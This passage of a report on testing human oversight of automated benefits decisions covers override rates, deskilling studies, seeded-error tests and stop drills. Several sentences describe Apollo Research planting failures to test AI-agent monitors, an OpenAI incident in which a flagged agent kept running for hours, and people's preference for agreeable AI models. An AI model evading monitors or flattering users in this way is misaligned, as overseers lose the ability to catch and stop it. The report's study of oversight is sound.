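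Choosing cases by risk prevents as many wrong refusals as hiring six people, provided that the 300 riskiest cases contain 60 of the 100 errors. If they contained only 30, the office would prevent 45 wrong refusals. If the rule did no better than chance, the office would prevent about 38, slightly fewer than now. More staff would help even if the rule was poor. Doing both might prevent about 70, so it would make sense to start with the rule, which costs little, and use the results to argue for more staff.

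The EDPS describes two dangers in reviewing only a sample of decisions. Reviewers may find a mistake after it has done harm, and people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. The benefits office can avoid the first danger by reviewing its sample before the letters go out. To limit the second, the EDPS recommends a representative sample, with closer scrutiny of high-risk cases and those in which the system has low confidence. Checking low-confidence cases wouldn't have caught the misread payslip, so the office should also check some cases at random.

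The budget also has to include the time that intervening takes. If writing the reason for an override takes ten minutes, the office's 97 overrides a week use about 16 hours. That is two hours for each reviewer, enough to handle 17 more cases. If a reviewer's target stays at 250, holding refusals puts her behind, and she can catch up by confirming them instead. The office should lower the target to allow for those hours.

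Targets can lead workers to disregard instructions even when their own safety is at stake. A US warehouse worker told Partnership on AI that software timed each of her tasks and that her employer often fired people who fell behind. She and her colleagues sometimes gave up safe lifting techniques to keep pace. In the same project, annotators in sub-Saharan Africa who tested new labelling software had no strict targets but could still earn bonuses. Partnership on AI thinks this gave them the time and freedom to work out what was wrong with the software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, staff had targets that rewarded volume and processed automated debt notices without proper review.

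### Signs that authority exists only on paper

An auditor can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are catching the model's errors. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation 95 per cent of the time. Perfect reviewers in the benefits office would also agree with the model 95 per cent of the time, since 1,900 of its 2,000 recommendations are right. Reviewers who overrode 100 recommendations at random would have the same rate.

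It is more informative to watch someone override a decision and then follow the case. These findings should worry an auditor:

- Overriding takes a paragraph, an extra screen or a supervisor's signature, while confirming takes one click.
- The time allowed for a case is shorter than the time it takes to open and read the evidence.
- Hours spent on overrides count against the worker's target.
- The written guidance permits overrides but gives no examples of when to use them, or only examples of suspected fraud.
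- Supervisors ask for an explanation when someone disagrees with the system, but never when someone agrees.
- Two offices with similar cases have very different override rates, and staff in one of them say that their manager doesn't like overrides.
- Workers adjust the data they enter in order to get the result they think is right.
- Nobody can remember a pause or a full stop, or say who would have to approve one.

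Some of these have innocent explanations. A supervisor's signature may be there to prevent fraud, and two offices may serve different kinds of claimants. The auditor should ask the workers before drawing a conclusion, preferably without the manager in the room. A useful question is "When did you last want to stop a case, and what did you do?" A reviewer who describes a refusal she held last week, and what the irregular-income officer said about it, probably has the authority her job description gives her. If she says she confirmed a refusal she wanted to stop and hoped the claimant would appeal, the auditor should find out what consequences she would have faced for holding it.

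## Keeping the skills that checking depends on

A reviewer with the authority and time to hold a refusal also needs to be able to recognise back pay. If she joined the benefits office before it bought the model, she learned to do this by deciding claims herself. Now she spends most of the week reading the model's recommendations, and colleagues who joined later have only ever decided claims this way.

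### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but the operator no longer gets practice from running it day to day.

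Experienced operators change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot the target and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner again. He may not be able to tell whether the plant is behaving oddly because of a fault or because of his own corrections.

Reviewers don't need fast manual skills, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge are more relevant to them. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting on it and finding out whether it worked. Bainbridge doubted that operators would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. A training slide about back payments probably can't replace practice on a few dozen real payslips.

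She also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. The call workers in Allegheny County had likewise learned to judge reports before the county introduced its risk score. An office that relies on such staff may get good results for years and discover the problem only when they retire.

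The most reliable systems give people the least practice at catching errors, so those systems may require the most investment in training. If the benefits office's model improved until wrong recommendations were rare, the manager would probably see that as a reason to spend less on training.

### Losing a skill or never learning it

An experienced reviewer can lose a skill, and a new reviewer may never acquire it because the model does the work that would have taught her. The office can also end up with nobody who understands a claim from upload to letter, even if everyone is good at their own step. Practice may help the experienced reviewer, but the new one needs teaching, and the office needs to keep a few people who can do the whole job.

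Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* also uses "deskilling" in a milder sense, for tools that help novices more than experts. In one study it reviews, an AI assistant for customer-support agents raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34 per cent but hardly helped the most skilled. This suggests that people can now do the job with less skill, but it doesn't show that anyone lost skills.

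### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

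Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, which was still no better than before they started using it.

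Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and suspects the heavier workload may explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this too. The number rose because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what the doctors found. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, and adjusting for this may not have removed all of its effect.

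Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, the doctors mostly needed to look harder, and more training in recognising adenomas might not have helped much.

A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with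 the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but most offices that buy an AI system plan to keep it.

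The Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss either. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and this group was also gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unaided detection didn't fall after AI was introduced, but their study ran for three years, so growing experience could have hidden a loss there too. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

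### Programmers learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is experimental. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year, and that none knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

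According to Anthropic, which published the research and sells AI coding tools, the group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it 67 per cent. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors, a skill programmers need to check an AI's code. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors while working, which apparently helped them understand the library.

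How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored at least 65 per cent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But the participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked conceptual questions might have learned more anyway. The experiment also covered only one library and a short period of work, so it doesn't show whether the programmers with AI would have caught up after a few months on the job.

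Relying on AI may also make it harder to learn to explain a decision. Crowston and Bolici describe a study of 97 analysts who rated mutual funds and wrote reports giving their reasons. Analysts who saw an algorithm's rating made better recommendations in simple cases, but their explanations got worse, especially among the junior analysts. Similarly, a new reviewer at the benefits office could learn to confirm the right refusals without learning to explain them to claimants.

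### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a company that replaced its accounting software with a less automated product. As Crowston and Bolici summarise the case, the accountants, and therefore the company, could no longer carry out a particular accounting process without the old software, and the company had serious difficulties when it made the change.

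This could happen without the software failing. The benefits office might change suppliers for an ordinary reason, such as price, and would then need someone who could tell whether the new payslip reader had handled a back payment correctly. If only the old supplier's employees had ever worked that out, the office would struggle even to choose a replacement.

One company can't show how common this is or how quickly it happens elsewhere. But the case shows why testing individual workers isn't enough. An office could have excellent correction clerks, reviewers and phone agents but nobody who knows how their work fits together.

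### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues, whose work on approval fatigue was discussed earlier, also make the more ambitious claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

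| Step | Evidence | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|
| People supervising agents stop examining the work closely | Research on experienced developers using coding agents, and users' own accounts | Directly, although it doesn't measure how many errors they miss |
| With less practice, they lose skills or never develop them | Research on essay writing with language models and on automation in other fields | Indirectly, because the tools and tasks are different |
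| They become less able to step in when something goes wrong | Bainbridge's argument and research on operators who are "out of the loop" | Mostly by analogy with industrial plants and aviation |
| Their careless approvals teach future systems to produce work that is easy to approve | Research showing that people prefer AI models that agree with them | Only as a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop |

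Researchers found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can spot a mistake. The colonoscopy and programming studies are more useful here because they measured what people could do without AI. Neither involved an agent working through a long task, though, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report measuring the same overseers before and after months of supervising such an agent.

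The analogy with aviation and industrial plants also has limits. An operator may have seconds to take over from a failing machine. A reviewer still needs to recognise that something is wrong, but she can then put the claim on hold and ask a colleague. However, a wrong refusal letter looks like any other, whereas a failing plant usually gives some physical sign of trouble.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions that are part of a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise such actions well. The argument gives employers good reason to monitor overseers' skills, but not to assume that those skills will inevitably decline.

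### The case for letting skills go

Some skills are no longer worth the effort. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of calculating with logarithm tables, which most people gave up without losing anything important. A doctor no longer needs to work out every risk score by hand, but still needs to notice when a number makes no medical sense. Staff at the benefits office don't need to go back to typing incomes from payslips into a form.

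AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so this is weak evidence, but it points in the opposite direction from the Polish study. Crowston and Bolici also mention a system, designed around how experts organise their knowledge, that improved novices' skills.

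Compulsory manual work can be a waste of time. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to a steadily running machine, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Working unaided can also harm the people a service is for if the AI would have made a better decision, and a claimant shouldn't lose his housing support so that a reviewer can stay in practice.

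These are good objections to preserving every old task, but they don't settle whether people also learned something from those tasks. Yao distinguishes an obsolete task from an obsolete way of learning, and the distinction applies to payslips. Typing in incomes was dull, but after a few hundred payslips a clerk knew what a back payment looked like. The office can drop the typing, but then it has to find another way to teach clerks to recognise one. Yao's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how much people learn from such tasks, so the office would have to ask its older staff what they learned and how.

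### Practice, rotation, apprenticeship and simulation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Suppose each reviewer decides 5 per cent of her 250 weekly cases, or 12.5 on average, without seeing the recommendation. If these cases take 12 minutes each instead of 7.2, they use one extra hour of her thirty. Across eight reviewers, that is eight hours a week, enough time to check about 67 other refusals.

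If the office picks practice cases at random, about one in twenty will contain a wrong recommendation, and each reviewer will get one only every week or two. She would get two or three a week if the cases came from the 300 refusals with a sharp change in pay, where one in five is wrong. She also needs some ordinary cases, or she may start seeing back pay where there is none.

She should record her decision and reasons before the recommendation appears. If her decision and the recommendation disagree, an irregular-income officer can settle the case before a letter goes out. This gives her the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential, and it protects the claimant. Without that feedback, she could make the same mistake 12 times a week and become more confident in it.

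There is no good evidence that an hour a week is enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors in Poland still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more than 5 per cent, but their unaided detection rate fell. Perhaps they needed feedback or a lighter workload more than practice. The office should treat 5 per cent as a starting point and increase it, or try something else, if reviewers' unaided decisions get worse.

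Rotation can mean moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted work, or between stations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, to prevent fatigue as well as dependence on the AI. The Polish centres effectively alternated between assisted and unassisted days, with discouraging results. But they had no comparison group of doctors who used AI every day, and the skills of such a group might have declined more.

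Rotating between stations is better for learning how a process fits together. A reviewer who spends a day a month correcting payslip fields will learn which documents the program misreads, and in an afternoon on the phones she will hear what claimants say about them. That would help most with the problem the accountants' company had. But it doesn't teach her to decide a claim, because someone can work at every station without ever having to put the facts together. Rotation also costs more when each station takes long training, and it gives more people access to personal data.

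An apprenticeship on whole cases makes more sense for new staff than occasional practice. For the first few weeks, a new reviewer could decide claims from upload to letter beside an experienced officer, without seeing the model's recommendations. Later she could use the model to question her own reasoning, much as the more successful programmers asked the AI about concepts. She would confirm refusals alone only once she could explain her decisions without the model's help.

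These studies don't show how many cases she would need. As a rough comparison, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainee doctors detected more adenomas after about 140 supervised colonoscopies. At 19.2 minutes a case, the time this office needs for whole-case work, 140 claims would take about 45 hours. A beginner might need twice as long, and her supervisor would lose some time too. The training would therefore take a new reviewer three weeks, which seems reasonable for someone who will confirm thousands of refusals a year.

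Simulation lets people practise on rare cases without risk to anyone. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that only quick, precise reactions required a realistic one. A benefits office could run a simple simulation by taking closed claims whose correct outcome is known, removing the names and the decision, and asking reviewers to decide them again. Five cases a month would take each reviewer an hour, and a team could discuss the ones they disagreed about.

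The collection would contain only mistakes somebody had already found. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults. A reviewer who has practised on 20 back payments should recognise the 21st, but may still miss a payslip in a foreign currency. She would benefit more from learning to ask what any unusual figure represents, which document it came from and what else in the file it should agree with.

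Staff may want the practice more than their managers expect. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills. Reviewers who ask to decide more claims themselves may likewise be asking because they value their skills rather than because they distrust the model.

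### Choosing the skills to keep

The office can start with the decisions that people still have to check, explain or take over. For each, it should ask what someone must know to notice a mistake and whether another safeguard would catch it. Reviewers need to understand what period a payment covers to notice a misread payslip. They don't need to add up a year of wages by hand, since a calculator is reliable and anyone can check the total.

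Whether people need regular practice also depends on how much time they would have to relearn the skill. A rule that a reviewer looks up twice a year can stay in the manual. Judging whether a self-employed person's accounts are plausible takes much longer to learn, so the office should keep people in practice even if they rarely need that skill. Written procedures help but can't cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

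Not everyone needs every skill. Yao argues that capacity should be spread among the people affected, the staff who deal with them and the specialists, so that claimants don't depend on a few experts they can't reach. In the benefits office, every reviewer should be able to question an income figure, and every phone agent should know whom to send a caller to. Only a few people need to be able to decide any claim from start to finish.

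Those few could not replace the system if it broke down. Even at 15 minutes each, 10,000 claims a week would take 2,500 hours, or about 83 people working 30 hours each. But if 500 of the claims were urgent, four or five people could handle them while the other claims waited. The same people could compare a new supplier's results with their own decisions before the office relied on it. The group should include someone likely to be there in five years, and its members need to keep deciding whole claims in the meantime.

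## Testing whether the arrangement works

The benefits office keeps the reviewer's name, the time and the word "confirmed" for every refusal. An auditor who asked for proof of human oversight would get 2,000 of these records for each week. They would look the same whether the reviewer had read the payslip or clicked through while talking to a colleague.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this problem in recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh one candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject another with a single click because an automated process gave them a low score. Both candidates' files record a human decision. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls the careless kind of review "ceremonial review" and warns that overloaded reviewers tend to slip into it.

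To find out which kind of review it has, the office can turn each condition for good oversight into something it can measure.

| Condition | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Workers know the process | Ask them what will happen next to real cases | Reviewers think that someone else checks the income after them |
| They catch errors | Plant known errors in the queue | Most of the planted errors get through |
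| They have time | Compare actual review times with the 12 minutes a full check takes | The typical review takes two minutes |
| Their overrides take effect | Follow overrides through to the letter or payment | The claimant gets a refusal anyway |
| Warnings arrive in time | Time a practice stop | The letters leave before anyone with authority hears |

### Why the override rate misleads

Most offices already know their override rate. Here it is 97 in 2,000, or 4.85 per cent. Reviewers who overrode 97 cases at random would have the same rate, so it doesn't show whether they overrode the right ones.

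| | The office's reviewers | 97 overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| Wrong refusals caught, out of 100 | 40 | about 5 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 57 | about 92 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 41% | 5% |
| Share of confirmed refusals that were wrong | 3.2% | 5% |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. A high override rate proves much less, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases.

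Whole-case officers could decide the 97 overridden claims again. This would take about 31 hours, at 19.2 minutes per claim, and would easily distinguish reviewers who are right 41 per cent of the time from reviewers who are guessing. It wouldn't reveal what the reviewers missed. For that, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system.

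Errors are rare among those cases. A sample of 200 confirmed refusals would take 64 hours to decide again and would contain about six errors. With so few, the office could only estimate that its reviewers had missed between 20 and 120 errors that week, which puts their detection rate between about 25 and 65 per cent. The sample is still worth taking because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of. But measuring the detection rate precisely requires more errors than occur naturally in the queue.

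### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real cases. Airports have used the method for years. Their software inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray scans of roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the bags that security staff examine. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional.

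Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 officers at one European airport examined over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. However, the covert tests were harder, and officers caught only 79 per cent of the real items. The scores therefore identify the better officers but overstate how many real threats they would find.

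AI companies have begun to use seeded errors, though mostly to test software. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that their organisation, Apollo Research, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. They know of no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose measuring the share of planted failures that get past both the monitors and the people.

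The benefits office could run its own test like this:

1. List the faults that matter most, such as misread back pay, a missing household member or a rent figure from an old lease. Include some faults that the system has really produced and some that it hasn't.
2. Build each test case from a closed claim whose correct outcome is known. Change the identifying details, enter the wrong fact and run the claim through the real model, so that the screen looks normal.
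3. Ask two experienced officers to decide each case separately from the full file. Discard any case on which they disagree, because a reviewer can't fairly be said to have missed an error that experts dispute.
4. Write down the number of cases, the lowest acceptable detection rate and what the office will do if reviewers fall below it. ICO's *Human review* also asks organisations to document their sample size and tolerances.
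5. Mix the cases into the ordinary queue at random, along with some test claims that the model got right. Otherwise, reviewers could succeed by overriding anything that looks like a test.
6. Record whether each reviewer opened the payslip, what she decided and why. Someone who rejects a refusal because of the rent hasn't caught a misread income.
7. Tell her the result soon afterwards and show her the line in the file that would have revealed the mistake.

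The office can also upload a few complete claims containing payslips that the program is known to misread. These test the whole process, because they might be caught at any station. If the reviewers catch 40 per cent and nobody else catches any, 60 per cent will reach the stage where a letter would go out.

### How many cases the test needs

For a detection rate p and a margin of error d, the number of seeded errors needed for 95 per cent confidence is approximately

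n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

With p at 0.4, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 seeded errors. Halving the margin to 5 points requires four times as many, or about 369.

The office might use 96 test cases, so that each of its eight reviewers gets 12. Spread over four weeks, that is 24 a week, which would take less than three hours to review. If the reviewers caught 38, their detection rate would probably be between 30 and 50 per cent. Running 369 in the same four weeks would nearly double the share of wrong cases in the queue. People find things more easily when those things are more common, so the test would overstate the reviewers' detection rate. It would be better to spread the 369 over almost four months, at 24 a week.

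The formula assumes that the cases are independent and represent the errors the office cares about. If all 96 cases were misread back payments, the office could not use the result to estimate how errors about rent are handled. If it wants a separate figure for each type of error, with the same margin, it needs about 92 cases of each type.

Comparing two arrangements also takes many cases. Suppose the office puts the payslip on the reviewer's screen and tests another 96 cases. The margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 14 percentage points, so an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent would probably be clear, but one from 40 to 50 could easily be due to chance.

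### Realistic cases and watchful reviewers

Reviewers may learn to spot the test instead of the error. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 projected images. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic because the item sat at an impossible angle or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent for items projected into bags.

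The benefits office could easily make similar mistakes by inventing a claimant with a round salary, no earlier letters on file or a street that nobody at the office has heard of. Basing the planted cases on closed claims avoids much of this. After the test, the tester can also show a few reviewers a mixture of real and planted cases and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, the next set should be more realistic.

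Test scores can also rise because people recognise the test cases. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from officers improving and how much from their recognising the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year. An office with eight reviewers who talk to each other should probably replace its cases much faster and keep the list secret.

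The office should tell staff that it runs tests. Airport officers know about theirs, and staff who discover a hidden test have good reason to distrust the next message from management. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who expect a test may be more careful, so the result describes how reviewers work while the office is testing them. If the office tests all year, those are the conditions it wants to measure, but a single announced week in March is weak evidence of how reviewers work in June.

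### Escaped cases and punished reviewers

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid plastic explosives in the luggage of an unsuspecting passenger to test sniffer dogs at Poprad airport. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them, and its handler removed one batch but was then called to another job and forgot the second, which flew to Dublin. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reports that the Slovak authorities took three days to tell the Irish, and that Irish police held the passenger for several hours before letting him go.

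The dog had done its job, but the test relied on one man remembering to undo what he had set up. The benefits office should therefore never plant an error in a real person's claim. Its test claims need invented claimants, no working bank details, and a marker that makes the program that sends letters and payments block them automatically. Reviewers must not be able to see that marker. Each day, before the letters leave at 5 p.m., someone who didn't plant the test claims should count them and account for any that are missing.

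Managers may also be tempted to use the results to rank staff. Under EU rules, airport officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. Judging individuals this way requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, meaning how much of the variation between people reflects real differences in performance. Reliability reached 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, with about 100 images per officer. For decisions about individuals, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

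With 12 cases each, luck would decide much of the ranking. Even if all eight reviewers were equally good and caught 40 per cent of errors in the long run, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would catch two or fewer of her 12. A manager who disciplined her would be punishing bad luck, and the other seven would learn to override anything doubtful. The detection rate would then rise, but the reviewers would also reverse more correct refusals.

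Individual results are more useful as private feedback. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment by Walter, Biermann and Horton on people who received advice from an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm helped more of them recognise that it was biased, but it didn't improve their decisions. Feedback on their past decisions improved both. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task and the system stay the same, which is roughly true of reviewing payslips between software updates.

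### Tests across stations

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers do their own step. Three cheaper tests look at how the steps fit together.

The office can trace known errors backwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for each defect in AI-generated work, how serious it was, whether and how a person had reviewed it, and how long it went unnoticed. The office could do this for 20 wrong refusals that came to light through appeals, phone calls or audits. For each one, the tester finds the earliest station where the evidence existed and checks whether the worker there could have seen it. If the payslip was available to the reviewer in 15 of the 20 cases but she opened it in only two, a better screen would probably help more than another warning about automation bias.

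Another test is to have reviewers predict what will happen to their claims. The tester shows each reviewer ten claims from her own queue and asks who will handle each one next, what will happen if she holds it and who will look at the income after her. The tester then compares her answers with what happened. The right answer to the last question is usually "nobody". If five of the eight reviewers say "the letter clerk", the office has found a dangerous misunderstanding in an afternoon. The office would have to try this test out for itself, and no study has established what score is good enough.

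A stop drill tests whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the event to the alarm, from the alarm to the start of human review, and from then to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, almost nine-tenths of the total delay. An organisation that measured only how quickly its staff opened alerts would have rated this response highly.

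In the benefits office, the drill could begin at 10 a.m., when a tester phones an agent with the day's third complaint about back pay. It measures the time until no more refusals of that type can go out. The agent can pause the caller's claim at once, but she has to escalate the wider problem, and the person who receives her message may take two days to reply. On the earlier figures, about 24 more wrong refusals would go out in that time. The office would still fail even if everyone followed the rules. It could fix this by sending repeated complaints straight to a reviewer, who can pause one type of refusal for a day.

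The office should also practise stopping everything now and then. A team leader uses the real control, and the tester confirms that no letter leaves, including any already waiting at the printer. Testing the restart is just as important, because a program that releases all the held letters at once would defeat the purpose of stopping. The drill should last long enough for a queue to build up, because a team that can't work through the backlog will soon feel pressure to switch the system back on. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team able to review 50 cases a week would need years to clear 5,000 alarms (just under two at a steady pace).

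### Testing before the system goes live

Walter wanted the EU to require such tests before anyone could use a high-risk system. In the brief, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, he argued that the law relied on human overseers without checking whether they could do the job. He wanted the checks that high-risk systems already had to pass to include a test of whether people can judge the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version compares outcomes under human oversight with what they would have been if nobody had intervened. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he asked for randomised controlled trials.

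The benefits office could run a trial on closed claims. It would randomly assign each claim to reviewers working alone or to reviewers who see the model's recommendation, then compare both groups with the model by itself. The comparison should weigh each kind of mistake by how much it matters. The current reviewers prevent 40 wrong refusals and reverse 57 correct ones, so they do more good than harm only if a wrong refusal is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong payment. Most people would accept that ratio when someone may lose their home. Overriding the model at random would be worthwhile only if a wrong refusal were 19 times as bad.

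Reviewers will probably do better in a trial before launch than they will later, because they haven't yet spent months watching the model get most cases right. The office should repeat the trial after a few months and whenever the supplier changes the model.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why regulators may find human oversight requirements hard to enforce. Article 14 of the AI Act says that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. An inspector could check these abilities with a list of items such as "There is a stop button". This takes little effort, but an organisation can meet every item on the list without its overseers catching any errors.

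Testing what overseers catch gives better evidence, but it takes money and people who know how to run experiments. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test. Some requirements also lack a right answer to test against. Experts who agree that £2,400 was three months' pay may still disagree about whether a pattern of refusals is fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. Without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

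Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. But the benefits office would pass the checklist easily, because it has trained its reviewers, told them about automation bias and given them an override. Every high-risk system should therefore get at least a small test, even if its checklist is perfect. If preparing each of the 96 cases took an hour, the whole test would take about 108 hours, less than half the time the office spends on reviewing in one week. That may be too much for a very small organisation, which could share test cases with others that use the same software.

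Any threshold will have to be based on fairly little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Offices could add to the evidence by publishing their results, including the bad ones.

### When to redesign and when to withdraw

The office should set its limits before it sees the results, because a disappointing figure is easy to explain away later. Suppose it decides that reviewers must catch at least 60 per cent of misread incomes. If they catch 38 of 96, the likely range for their true catch rate reaches only 50 per cent, so they have clearly failed. If they catch 53, the range is about 45 to 65 per cent, which includes 60, so the office needs more cases before it can decide.

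A failure can have several causes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The tests help to separate these:

- Reviewers catch the errors when they work without the recommendation but miss them when they see it. The office should ask for their own judgement before it shows them the model's.
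- They miss the errors either way. They need the source document, more time or better training.
- They notice the errors but confirm the refusals. The office should look at targets, supervisors and the effort an override takes.
- They override the refusals but the letters go out anyway. The office should stop automatic letters that day and keep them stopped until a test case gets through correctly.
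- A stop drill finishes after the letters have left. The office should give someone closer to the problem the power to stop them, then repeat the drill.

If reviewers still add nothing after a redesign, Walter's two proposals call for different responses. The policy brief would limit or prohibit human oversight, while the magazine article would keep the system out of use in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The choice should depend on how the model performs alone. If its errors are rare and easy to reverse, the office can drop the review and stop advertising it. If the model wrongly refuses 100 people a week and reviewers can't reliably find them, removing the reviewers saves money but doesn't prevent the wrongful refusals.

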